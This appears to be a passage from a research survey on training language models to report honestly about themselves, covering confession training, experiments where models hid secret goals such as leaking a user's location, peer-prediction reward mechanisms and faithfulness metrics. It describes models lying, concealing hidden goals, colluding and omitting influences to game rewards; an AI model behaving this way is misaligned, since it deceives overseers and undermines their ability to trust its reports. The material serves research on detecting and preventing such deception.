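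Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work even in the worst case, so their counterexamples only have to be possible, not likely. They do consider it plausible that honesty on easy questions would generalise to hard ones. Another argument, from the work on confessions, is that a model usually can't predict exactly what a judge will notice, so a false denial carries some risk, while an admission with evidence is very likely to succeed. This argument is good when faults are blatant and judges are hard to predict. It weakens as models get better at predicting judges, and it doesn't help with faults that the judge almost never detects.

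Some defenders also argue that language models already tend to report honestly, and that training only needs to strengthen this tendency. Random mistakes by the judge might not weaken it much. But the mistakes that matter here are systematic, because a judge that misses cheating always favours the report that denies the cheating.

### Honesty or thoroughness

Even if confessions improve, the model may not have become more honest. GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well when asked, even before any confession training. OpenAI's researchers looked for deliberate omissions in its failed confessions and found none, either before or after training. Critics therefore suspect that training mostly made the model more thorough. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also found that models often admit lies without special training. It pressured models to lie, then removed the pressure and asked whether they had lied.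 Their answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

The developers reply that the model was unlikely to have improved only by learning the training judge's preferences, because the evaluation used situations unlike the training data and a judge focused on one specific misbehaviour. They also point to the word-count experiment, in which the model had learned to fool a grader and still confessed. They accept that confessions might mention more faults partly because they are longer, and that their results don't separate honesty from thoroughness. A more thorough confession is still useful, but we can learn little from it about how the training would affect a model that was trying to hide something.

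Testing this requires a model that already lies before honesty training begins. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to report honestly on their own answers, then tested them on five unfamiliar kinds of task. Three involved models they had previously trained to lie about unrelated facts. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%. They also trained models to be honest in a specially marked part of the output, but this worked no better than training them to be more honest in ordinary conversation. This is some evidence against relying on a separate confession format to produce honesty.

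The results depend on whether those models believed the opposite of what they said, because a model that has learned a false fact isn't lying when it repeats it. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that models trained to lie often lack that opposing belief, which makes both successes and failures hard to interpret.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) put GPT-4.1 in situations where it clearly lied. Alongside the user's task, they gave it a hidden goal, such as sharing the user's location with an outside email address, and told it to keep the goal secret. When they questioned it afterwards, it always denied having one.

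To make the model more honest, the researchers fine-tuned it with supervised learning on 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared once with a correct answer and once with a false one, for 770 examples. In each example, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant replied honestly. None of the examples involved a hidden goal.

After training, the model admitted to its hidden goals almost every time and falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. Further questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, compared with none before training. The model still pursued the hidden goals about as often as before, so the change in its reports did not come from having less to admit.

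The method worked well only when the model was also trained to give the false answers it then admitted to. When Li and colleagues put the false answers in the prompt and trained only the admissions, the model revealed no details of its hidden goals. The original GPT-4.1 already admitted such errors, so it probably had little to learn from these examples. Training the model to give false answers, without the admissions, reduced the accuracy of its later reports from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Training it to admit those answers could then correct some real dishonesty.

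The admissions also had to match what the model believed. Li and colleagues chose very hard questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. When they trained it to call those answers false, most of the effect on hidden goals disappeared. Training it to call them true restored much of the effect, because it believed them. A judge that rewards confessions for being factually correct may therefore do less for honesty when the model is sincerely mistaken.

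The experiment has two important limits. The hidden goal was written in the prompt, so the model could confess by repeating an instruction, without knowing what had caused its behaviour. To confess, the model also had to disobey an order to keep the goal secret. After training, it followed system instructions over conflicting user instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%, so part of the gain may reflect weaker obedience to system instructions.

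Training on known lies doesn't always help with new ones. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies that open models had produced. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, the detectors barely outperformed untrained models prompted to detect lies, and often did worse than larger prompted models. A judge trained on examples of dishonesty could therefore have the same weakness as the model it is judging, catching familiar lies but missing new ones.

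## How can honesty be rewarded when no one knows the true answer?

When a judge has no way to check what people report, one way to reward honesty is to compare each person's report with those of others who saw the same thing. Economists and computer scientists call this peer prediction. They developed it for product reviews, surveys and peer grading, where checking every report would cost too much or there is no objective answer.

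### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose a shop gives a rater one point when their report on a product matches another rater's. Each product has a 90% chance of being good. A rater who tries it finds it good 90% of the time if it is good and 20% if it is not. Raters make mistakes independently, and everyone knows these figures.

A rater sees "bad" with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. Even then, the product is still good with probability 0.09/0.17, or about 0.53. The rater therefore expects a peer to say "good" with probability

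0.53 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.2 ≈ 0.57.

Even if everyone else is honest, a rater whose true answer is "bad" earns an average of 0.43 points by saying so and 0.57 by lying and saying "good". If all the raters always say "good", each earns the full point, compared with an average of 0.81 when everyone is honest.

### Subtracting agreement across different items

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) corrects for this by using several items. A rater earns a point for agreeing with a peer on the same item, but loses a point if their report on a second item matches the peer's report on a third. The designer arranges the comparisons so that each report counts once towards the reward and once towards the deduction. A rater therefore gains points overall only if their reports match the peer's more often on the same item than on unrelated ones.

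For the shop's products, the expected payments with an honest peer are:

| Rater sees | Rater reports | Match on same product | Match on different product | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 0.43 | 0.17 | +0.26 |
| Bad | Good | 0.57 | 0.83 | −0.26 |
| Good | Good | 0.88 | 0.83 | +0.05 |
| Good | Bad | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.05 |

If all raters always say "good", they agree on every product, but they also agree across different products, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0. Honest raters earn 0.088 on average.

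Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that full effort and honesty form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by being the only one to change strategy. No other equilibrium gives raters a higher reward. Their proof assumes that there are two possible answers, that raters who make an effort are right more than half the time, and that raters can't tell the items apart before examining them.

The payments must also cover raters' effort. If testing a product costs a rater $1, a point must be worth more than about $11. The average payment shrinks when one answer is nearly certain in advance. If 99% of products were good, honest raters would earn only about 0.01 points, so paying people to look for rare faults would be expensive.

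### Scoring a forecast of the peer's report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) describes an older mechanism that needs only one product. The mechanism turns each rater's report into a forecast of a peer's report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. The peer's report serves as the observable outcome that the rule requires. In one example, the system treats "bad" as a forecast that the peer will say "good" with probability 0.57, and "good" as a forecast of 0.88.

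A rater who saw "bad" believes the first forecast. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting "bad" gives an expected score of −0.68, compared with −0.99 for reporting "good". The rater doesn't have to calculate anything, but must trust the system to calculate the scores correctly.

This works if different observations lead to different forecasts, and Miller and colleagues show that they do, except by coincidence. The system must also know how common good products are and how often raters err. It could estimate these figures from past ratings, but a rater may know more, for example that this product comes from a bad batch. The system's forecast would then differ from the rater's own, and a false report might bring the two closer. Miller and colleagues suggest asking raters for such background beliefs separately, preferably before they try the product.

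Even with the right figures, honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone says "good", each rater scores ln 0.88 = −0.12, and anyone who switches to "bad" scores −0.56. Honest raters average −0.42, so the uninformative equilibrium gives a higher score. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that when two raters judge one item with two possible answers and report only their answers, any scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium with a higher reward.

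*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a modified version that uses more raters and rewards truth-telling more than any other equilibrium, although it still requires full knowledge of the probabilities.

### Asking raters to predict one another

According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), a designer who doesn't know the probabilities can either use reports on many items, as Dasgupta and Ghosh did, or ask the raters what they expect others to say.

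Drazen Prelec took the latter approach in his Bayesian Truth Serum of 2004. Each respondent answers a survey question and also predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. An answer then receives the score

ln (actual share giving the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

This rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The respondent also receives a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

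Suppose many people rate one of the shop's products and predict what share of raters will say "bad". If the product is bad, 80% say "bad", but the geometric mean of their predictions is only 33%, so "bad" scores ln(0.80/0.33) = +0.88. If it is good, 10% say "bad" and the mean prediction is 13%, so "bad" scores −0.29. A rater who saw "bad" thinks these cases are about equally likely, so their expected score is +0.26 for answering "bad" and −0.50 for answering "good". People who saw "bad" predict more "bad" reports than the others do, so each of them expects "bad" to be more common than the average prediction.

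The designer doesn't need to know the prior, but the respondents must share one. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) describes Prelec's result as applying to an infinite number of respondents. Under that assumption, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher total payment. Later versions work with small groups, but in some, another equilibrium can have a higher total payment. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that one such version pays the maximum when everyone gives the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues object that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities, which makes the extra question a practical burden.

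### When there are more than two answers

Subtracting chance agreement can fail when some answers are similar. Suppose raters label photographs as "ape", "monkey" or "leopard", each with probability one third. The entries below show how much more or less often two honest raters give each pair of labels than if their labels were independent.

| | Peer says ape | Peer says monkey | Peer says leopard |
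|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater says ape** | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.08 |
| **Rater says monkey** | +0.03 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| **Rater says leopard** | −0.08 | −0.08 | +0.16 |

Honest raters each earn 0.26, the sum of the diagonal. If both raters discard a real distinction by calling every ape a monkey, each earns 0.32, because the pairs of ape and monkey also count as agreement.

Shnayder and colleagues tested how often this problem might arise, using 325,523 peer assessments of answers to 104 questions in online courses. Subtracting chance agreement is safe if one grader's choice of a grade always makes a peer less likely to choose any other grade. This was true for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more than three. Neighbouring grades tended to occur together, so graders could have gained by reporting them as the same grade.

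Their solution, the correlated agreement mechanism, gives a point for every pair of reports with a positive entry in such a table, even if the reports differ. As before, it subtracts the same score for reports on different items. An ape–monkey pair now earns a point, and honest raters get 0.32.

No strategy has a higher expected payment than honest reporting. The expected payment is the sum of the table's entries, each multiplied by 1 if the resulting reports earn a point and by 0 if they don't. Honest reporting includes exactly the positive entries, which gives the largest possible sum. A rater who always gives the same answer includes whole columns, and each column adds up to zero, so the expected payment is zero.

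However, merging apes and monkeys also earns 0.32, so the raters no longer gain by merging, but they don't lose either. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that such ties can't occur when the peer is honest and no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative entries. Here, "ape" and "monkey" have the same pattern. Shnayder and colleagues proved that for some tables, including this one, no way of scoring pairs of reports makes honesty strictly better than merging and every other strategy except relabelling. In their course data, about half of the questions had no two answers with the same pattern.

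The designer needs to know only the signs in the table, and can estimate them from the reports themselves if there are enough items. Raters have little to gain by distorting these estimates, because honest reports scored with the correct signs already earn the maximum reward.

### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck explained these mechanisms with one principle: pay each rater the mutual information between their reports and a peer's. Let X be what the rater sees, Y what the peer reports, and s(X) what the rater reports under some strategy s. The data-processing inequality states that

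I(s(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

A strategy can only process what the rater saw, so it may lose information about the peer's report but can't add any. In the shop, the mutual information between two honest raters is 0.058 bits per product. If one rater hides half of their bad experiences, that figure falls to 0.025 bits and both raters earn less.

The inequality holds whatever strategy the peer uses, so no strategy earns more than honesty, even if others lie. Kong and Schoenebeck call such a mechanism dominantly truthful. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) also requires honesty to earn strictly more than uninformative reporting when others are honest, which rules out giving everyone the same reward whatever they report.

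This principle also explains the scoring-rule mechanism. Honest raters scored −0.415 on average, while a forecast that ignored their reports would have scored −0.456. The difference is about 0.04, which converts to the same 0.058 bits.

Mutual information depends on the probabilities of all the pairs of reports, but the designer sees only a sample. Kong and Schoenebeck assumed a very large number of questions. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains why a fixed number isn't enough for an exact result. The expected value of any payment based on a fixed number of questions is a polynomial in the probabilities, and Shannon's mutual information isn't a polynomial.

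Kong found a measure that is one, the determinant, and published it in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019). For the shop, the table of joint probabilities has 0.733 for two "good" reports, 0.073 for two "bad" reports and 0.097 for each of the mixed pairs. Its determinant is

0.733 × 0.073 − 0.097² = 0.0441.

A rater who changes strategy multiplies the determinant by the determinant of the new strategy's table of probabilities. For example, hiding half of the bad experiences multiplies it by 0.5. No strategy can multiply it by more than 1 in absolute value, and only honesty and relabelling reach 1, so the data-processing argument still applies.

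To turn this into a payment, the designer divides the items into two groups, counts how often each pair of reports occurs in each group, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables of counts. On average, the product is a fixed multiple of the squared determinant of the table of true probabilities. With C possible answers, 2C items are enough, and the designer doesn't need to know any probabilities.

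With so few items, though, the payment is mostly noise. For four of the shop's products, an honest rater would receive +1 about 1.2% of the time, −1 about 0.4% of the time, and otherwise nothing. The expected payment is only 0.008, so a rater would need many repetitions to notice the reward for honesty. According to *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures*, later work studied a broader family of measures, partly to improve incentives for effort.

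### Which strategies can still compete with honesty

The mechanisms differ in what they require and in which strategies can match or beat honesty when raters don't collude on particular items.

| Mechanism | Requires | Can pay more than honesty | Can pay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | One item | Always giving the same answer | Relabelling |
| Scored forecast of a peer | One item, known probabilities | Always giving the same answer | – |
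| Bayesian Truth Serum | One item, very many raters, their predictions | – | Relabelling |
| Agreement minus chance | Several items | Merging similar answers, if there are more than two | Relabelling |
| Correlated agreement | Several items, known signs | – | Merging, some relabellings |
| Mutual information | Very many items | – | Relabelling |
| Determinant | At least 2C items | – | Relabelling |

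Relabelling means that everyone consistently swaps the answers, for instance saying "bad" for "good" and "good" for "bad". Kong and Schoenebeck proved that, in general, no mechanism can reward honesty more than relabelling unless the designer knows something about the probabilities. The swapped reports would look exactly like honest reports from a world where most products are bad. If the shop knows most products are good, it can tell the difference. Under the scored-forecast mechanism, raters who all swapped their answers would average −0.89 instead of −0.42. Relabelling seems unlikely among human raters, since they would have to coordinate on it and would gain nothing.

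Low effort is a more practical concern. Even when honesty earns the most, a rater gains nothing by working if all their peers answer at random. Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that a few trusted raters can prevent everyone from settling into random answers, even if the system can't identify the trusted raters, because any chance of comparison with an honest peer makes an honest report worth something. In practice, though, that chance can't be too small. If it were 1% and testing a product cost $1, a point would have to be worth over $1,100, and the shop would be paying about $100 per review once everyone became honest.

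Experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether people settle on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues cite one study with compelling evidence that this is a problem and another in which it wasn't, possibly because there were too many answers to coordinate on. They also report that in simulations where raters learn from their payments, honesty was much more stable when it paid more than the alternatives.

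All of the mechanisms fail if raters share a secret list. For example, raters could agree in advance to call a random half of the products "good" and the rest "bad", without trying any. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh mechanism, they would always agree on the same product and agree half the time on different ones, so each would earn 0.5, almost six times as much as an honest rater. The mutual information between their reports would rise from 0.058 bits to 1 bit. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because the list gives raters information about their peers' reports that they didn't get from the product.

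Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid the problem by assuming that raters don't know whom the system will compare them with. Choosing the peer at random after the reports are in, as Miller and colleagues suggest, makes collusion between two people harder, but doesn't help if everyone has the list. A colluder would do better by being honest only if trusted raters supplied at least about 85% of the comparisons. Miller and colleagues also suggest funding each rater's payment from another's, so that the group as a whole can't profit. They also propose looking for suspicious patterns and then calling in an outside expert, but the expert would have to check the true answer.

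Finally, the reports must be correlated, and the correlation must come from what the designer is asking about. If two people's experiences have nothing in common, the designer can't use one person's report to reward the other for honesty. If the correlation comes from another source, the designer can end up rewarding the wrong report. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a review panel who can guess how a computer scientist will judge a proposal. If the panel asks only for one quality rating, the economist may earn a higher reward by reporting what the computer scientist is likely to think. Asking for a separate rating from each discipline's standpoint would remove this incentive, but only if the designer has thought of every signal the reviewers might share, including ones that take little effort to notice, like the length of an essay.

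## Would peer prediction make language models explain themselves honestly?

Language models suit peer prediction because a developer can give many of them the same question, keep them from communicating, and score them on thousands of items, which averages out much of the noise in the rewards. Several groups have used peer prediction to reward answers, reviews and labels without an answer key. None rewarded a model's account of its own reasons, so any conclusion about self-explanation is an inference from their results.

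### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

The closest test comes from Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several participant models answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer Aₜ, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer Aₛ. The participant that wrote Aₛ earns

log P(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log P(Aₜ).

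An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict what the others wrote. The expert doesn't need to know which answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share the same beliefs about how answers go together, and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected reward. Real models have different beliefs, so a second theorem assumes only that the beliefs come from one common distribution. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

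(16K/ε) · log(K/ε + |A|/δ).

Here ε is the most a model can gain by lying, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. K is the sum of two limits, one on how far an answer can shift the log-probability of another, and one on how far two models' log-probabilities can differ. If K is 3, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and there are four possible answers, the theorem requires about 2,300 participants and as many experts. Smaller pools may work, but the theorem doesn't cover the main experiments, which used four participants and one expert.

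In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to give convincing false answers. The expert, SmolLM-135M, had about a sixtieth as many parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 fields. Qiu and colleagues first made a Llama model less truthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy, and more of it than training on an ordinary judge's scores did, even when the judge had seven billion parameters. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that hadn't first been made less truthful.

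Small experts were also better than large ones at telling right answers from wrong. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
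| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The correlations are low partly because correctness is a yes-or-no outcome. In a separate test of detecting deception, ordinary judges did worse than chance against models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out the case alone and learns little from a witness, but a weak one depends on the testimony, so a misleading witness does more damage and scores worse. This explains why the correlation might shrink towards zero as the expert grows, but not why it became negative, meaning that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

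The scores' correlation with accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Three of the four copies in the training experiment were honest, so honest answers were usually in the majority. When Qiu and colleagues varied the proportion of honest models, using Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive models scored worse than honest ones if they were a minority, but better if they made up half the group or more. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still scored better in an even split, and the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The theorem doesn't rule out such failures, since it covers one model deviating from an honest group, not colluding models.

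### Written reviews and self-generated labels

Older peer prediction mechanisms can't handle free-text explanations because they need a short list of possible reports. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, solved this problem for reviews of scientific papers. They scored a review by the log-probability that a language model assigned to a second review of the same paper, given the first. Before scoring, another model rewrote both reviews in a standard form to reduce the reward for shared style.

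A superficial review can score well here by repeating what any reader would get from the abstract. A second version therefore shows the predicting model the abstract too, so a review scores higher only if it adds information. When Lu and colleagues replaced human reviews with GPT-4 reviews, which they treated as lower-effort work, the average score fell by 2.9 points without the abstract and by 5.4 with it. The differences in score varied widely, with standard deviations of 20.5 and 14.7. Assuming a normal distribution, which the differences roughly followed, the human review scored higher in about 56% of comparisons without the abstract and 64% with it. Lu and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to manipulate the score.

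A single model can also play every part. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds mutually predictable. For items xᵢ with labels yᵢ, they maximised

Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items),

minus a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as correct. Training on the resulting labels gave 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% for the true labels. On judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, it gave 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for labels from crowdworkers. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model built this way. On average it matched one trained with production-grade human labels, although it was worse at maths and code.

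The method finds whichever concept makes the labels easiest to predict. Wen and colleagues showed this with a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to connect the sun with poem quality, and the method did no better than guessing. Without the penalty for contradictions, the method almost always gave every item in the helpfulness task the same label.

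Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested elicitation methods on tasks where something else is more conspicuous than the truth. The methods included a variant of Wen and colleagues' search that needs less computation. In one task, they gave Llama models pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. In another, they asked whether political statements were factually accurate. The character's agreement made performance worse, and most methods sorted the political statements by political leaning instead of accuracy. Combining several predictors, or adding training on easy labelled questions, helped only partly.

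The character's opinion is almost the same cue as the professor's hint. A method that rewards mutual predictability could therefore select the answers that follow the hint, before anyone asks for an explanation.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for these successes and failures. It shows that Wen and colleagues' search, debate and repeated self-labelling all maximise, at least approximately, the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours under the pretrained model. This works when the pretrained model is a good guide to the truth. It may be a poor guide for self-explanation, because people wrote most of its training text. People explaining an exam answer in that text normally give a reason based on the subject matter, whether or not a professor's opinion swayed them.

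### What can a peer know about another model's reasons?

A wrong answer to a maths problem is wrong for everyone, so other models have evidence about it. The reason one model chose B may leave no evidence that a peer can see. Let W be the public text, meaning the prompt and the answer, and let Z be what only the explaining model knows about how it reached the answer. Let R be a peer's report. If the peer relies only on W, then

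P(R | W, Z) = P(R | W).

Once the expert has W, learning Z can't improve its forecast of R, so a payment for predicting the peer can't reward the model for revealing Z. This follows from the assumption alone, whichever scoring rule the designer uses. The choice of peers matters because it determines how much of Z is private.

Suppose models from other families see the same question and hint, and each explains its own answer. A model that rejected the professor's suggestion and chose C can truthfully say so, but this is weak evidence about why the first model chose B. If the designer instead asks them all to explain the first model's answer, the others can only guess, so the first model does best by writing what an informed outsider would guess. Its explanation could still help a reader predict its behavior, as in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, but the reward would not favor self-knowledge.

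Different models should share fewer mistakes than copies of one model, and it would be harder for them to develop a private code. There is some evidence that using different models helps with answers. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had judges built on different base models evaluate a generator's answers, and rewarded the judges with the determinant mechanism. They report accuracy gains of over 10% compared with existing methods on three sets of exam questions. However, their convergence proof keeps each judge close to a reference policy, such as truthful reporting, and doesn't show that judges that start with a shared mistake would abandon it.

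A developer could get a second report from the same model by asking it, in a fresh conversation, whether a professor's opinion would change its answer to the question, without showing it the answer it gave before. This report would draw on the same weights, so it might contain information that no outsider has. With no earlier answer to defend, the model would also have one less reason to rationalise. Guo and colleagues' work on introspective coupling suggests that trained models can answer such questions with some accuracy.

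The two reports would still share the model's mistakes about itself. They could agree because both are based on a rule of thumb such as "hints matter on hard questions", which is partly true, since hints have less effect when a model is nearly certain. The reward would then draw out the model's general beliefs about when hints work. It couldn't confirm that the hint decided the answer in a particular run, because the second conversation has no access to that run. If the developer instead reruns the question without the hint and compares the answers, the reward depends on the model's behaviour rather than a second report, which makes it the counterfactual test from earlier sections.

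Copies of the model that read the same prompt share weights and a situation, so they can all have evidence about a stable effect of the hint. Their errors can be correlated even though their random choices are independent. If each copy wrongly reports the hint's influence 20% of the time, and the errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong about 6% of the time. If the shared weights cause the error, all five are wrong together 20% of the time, and their agreement makes the mistake look well supported. Copies can also coordinate without a secret agreement, because the same prompt tends to suggest the same explanation to each.

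### When something is easier to report than the truth

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) develops this objection for students who grade one another's essays. A student can judge an essay's quality by reading it carefully, or notice its length at a glance. If all the students grade by length, they will agree on each essay and give different essays different grades, just as honest graders would. Subtracting the agreement expected by chance doesn't help, because length varies from essay to essay.

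Gao and colleagues proved that a mechanism that uses only the agents' reports, with no information about how those reports are distributed, cannot guarantee that honesty is the best equilibrium for everyone. It can reward only patterns of agreement, and the pattern it rewards most could come from essay quality in one class and essay length in another. If careful reading also takes effort, every such mechanism has cases in which all the students prefer the equilibrium based on length.

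In a model's explanation, the obvious rationalisation can serve the same role as essay length. If five copies of a model all switch from C to B because of the professor's line, each may defend B with the same textbook argument and leave out the professor. Their explanations then agree perfectly. On the next question they agree on a different argument, so a penalty for agreement across questions doesn't lower their reward either.

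The score used by Qiu and colleagues would also reward them. Suppose the expert gives this argument a probability of 0.125 before reading any explanation, and 0.9 after reading one copy's version. Each copy earns log₂(0.9/0.125), or about 2.8 bits, for helping to predict each of the others. A copy that adds "but I chose B because of the professor" earns nothing extra, since the other four don't mention the professor, and it may earn slightly less if the expert now expects them to. Leaving out the hint is therefore an equilibrium. Nobody has run this experiment, but the starting point is realistic, since models' visible answers already leave out most of the hints that influence them.

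A weak expert could make this worse. Qiu and colleagues got their best results from experts that couldn't solve the questions alone. Such an expert also can't work out the textbook argument from the prompt, so it would reward that argument highly. A stronger expert would predict the argument and give it little reward, but strong experts did badly in the tests on answers.

### How far can the objection be answered?

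The best reply is that an explanation can contain more than one signal. If all five copies give the textbook argument and also disclose the hint, each helps the expert predict both parts. If reading one disclosure raises the expert's probability of another from 35% to 95%, each copy scores about 1.4 bits more per peer on this question. This fits the theorem that no equilibrium gives a higher reward than honesty when beliefs are shared. Gao and colleagues' impossibility results also don't strictly apply, because a language model that supplies the forecasts adds knowledge of how reports are distributed.

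But the better equilibrium is useful only if training reaches it. A copy that discloses alone gains nothing, so several copies would have to change together. The reward would also favour disclosing anything the copies reliably mention, including a hint that they all read but none used.

Lu and colleagues' second version suggests a fix. The designer could have an outside model write the obvious justification for B, then show it to the expert along with the prompt and the answer. The textbook argument would then earn almost no reward, just as restating the abstract earns almost none in a review. In the five-copy example, staying silent about the hint would no longer be rewarded, but neither would being the only copy to disclose it. The tests on reviews support the principle, but nobody has tested it on explanations, and the designer has to identify the easy signal in advance.

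Gao and colleagues instead recommend spot checks. A trusted evaluator examines a random share of the items and rewards agents for agreeing with the trusted report, and agents receive a fixed payment for the rest. They compared this with using peer prediction on the unchecked items. For a wide range of peer prediction mechanisms, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's, they proved that the combination needs at least as many checks as spot checks alone to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone. If the other students are grading by length, peer prediction rewards each student for doing the same, and the checks have to outweigh that incentive.

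For a planted hint, a check means rerunning the model without it. Take the earlier model whose mentions agreed with the hint's true influence in 72.5% of balanced cases, compared with 50% for a model that never mentions hints. Suppose that disclosure costs it 0.05 in some other part of the reward, such as approval. With a fixed payment for unchecked cases, disclosure pays when

0.225p > 0.05,

so checking 22% of cases is enough. Now suppose that unchecked cases pay 1 for matching the other copies, which never mention the hint. The disclosing model mentions it in 37.5% of cases and loses the point each time, so disclosure pays only when

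0.225p − 0.375(1 − p) > 0.05.

This requires checking 71% of cases. If the expert already has the textbook argument, a lone discloser no longer loses anything to its peers, and the required share falls back to 22%. The figures are illustrative, but they show how a badly chosen peer reward could undo some of the benefit of checking.

Rerunning a model takes little compute, so a developer can check every planted hint, and peer prediction then adds little. It is more appealing for influences that nobody thought to test. Spot checks help with those influences only if a model that is honest in the checked cases is also honest in the unchecked ones. Gao and colleagues' proofs assume this by having each agent use the same strategy on every item. But a model that recognised the testable hints might disclose only those, as with planted opportunities to cheat.

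## How can a real gain in faithfulness be told from a higher score?

Every reported gain in faithfulness is a rise in some metric, often the one used as the reward. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that researchers who base claims about a model on its chain of thought should report a test of that text's faithfulness. This helps only if the test can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. Nobody knows the true reasons behind an ordinary answer, so researchers have built models whose reasons they do know.

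### Can the metrics recognise a faithful explanation?

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes pairs of altered models that give the same answer for different reasons. One copy of a model was given the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but the explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only to the first copy. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava planted the facts by stating them in the prompt and generated explanations to match.

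A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Random guessing would score 0.50. The table covers eight results per metric, one for each combination of four tasks (fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and multi-step questions) and two models (Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B).

| Metric | What it checks | Range of diagnosticity | Results above 0.50 |
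|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged | 0.51–0.61 | 8 of 8 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | The same input words drive the answer and the reasoning | 0.32–0.94 | 6 of 8 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | The same input words drive the answer and the explanation | 0.35–0.90 | 5 of 8 |
| Adding mistakes | An error in the reasoning changes the answer | 0.41–0.60 | 4 of 8 |
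| Filler tokens | Replacing the reasoning with dots changes the answer | 0.27–0.82 | 4 of 8 |
| Early answering | Cutting the reasoning short changes the answer | 0.29–0.75 | 2 of 8 |
| Simulatability | The explanation helps a simulator predict the answer | 0.01–0.08 | 0 of 8 |
| Counterfactual edits | The explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer | 0.00 | 0 of 8 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric, but only five of its eight results were significantly better than chance. No metric significantly beat chance on the multi-step questions. Using larger Qwen models, with up to 72 billion parameters, did not consistently improve the four metrics tested on them.

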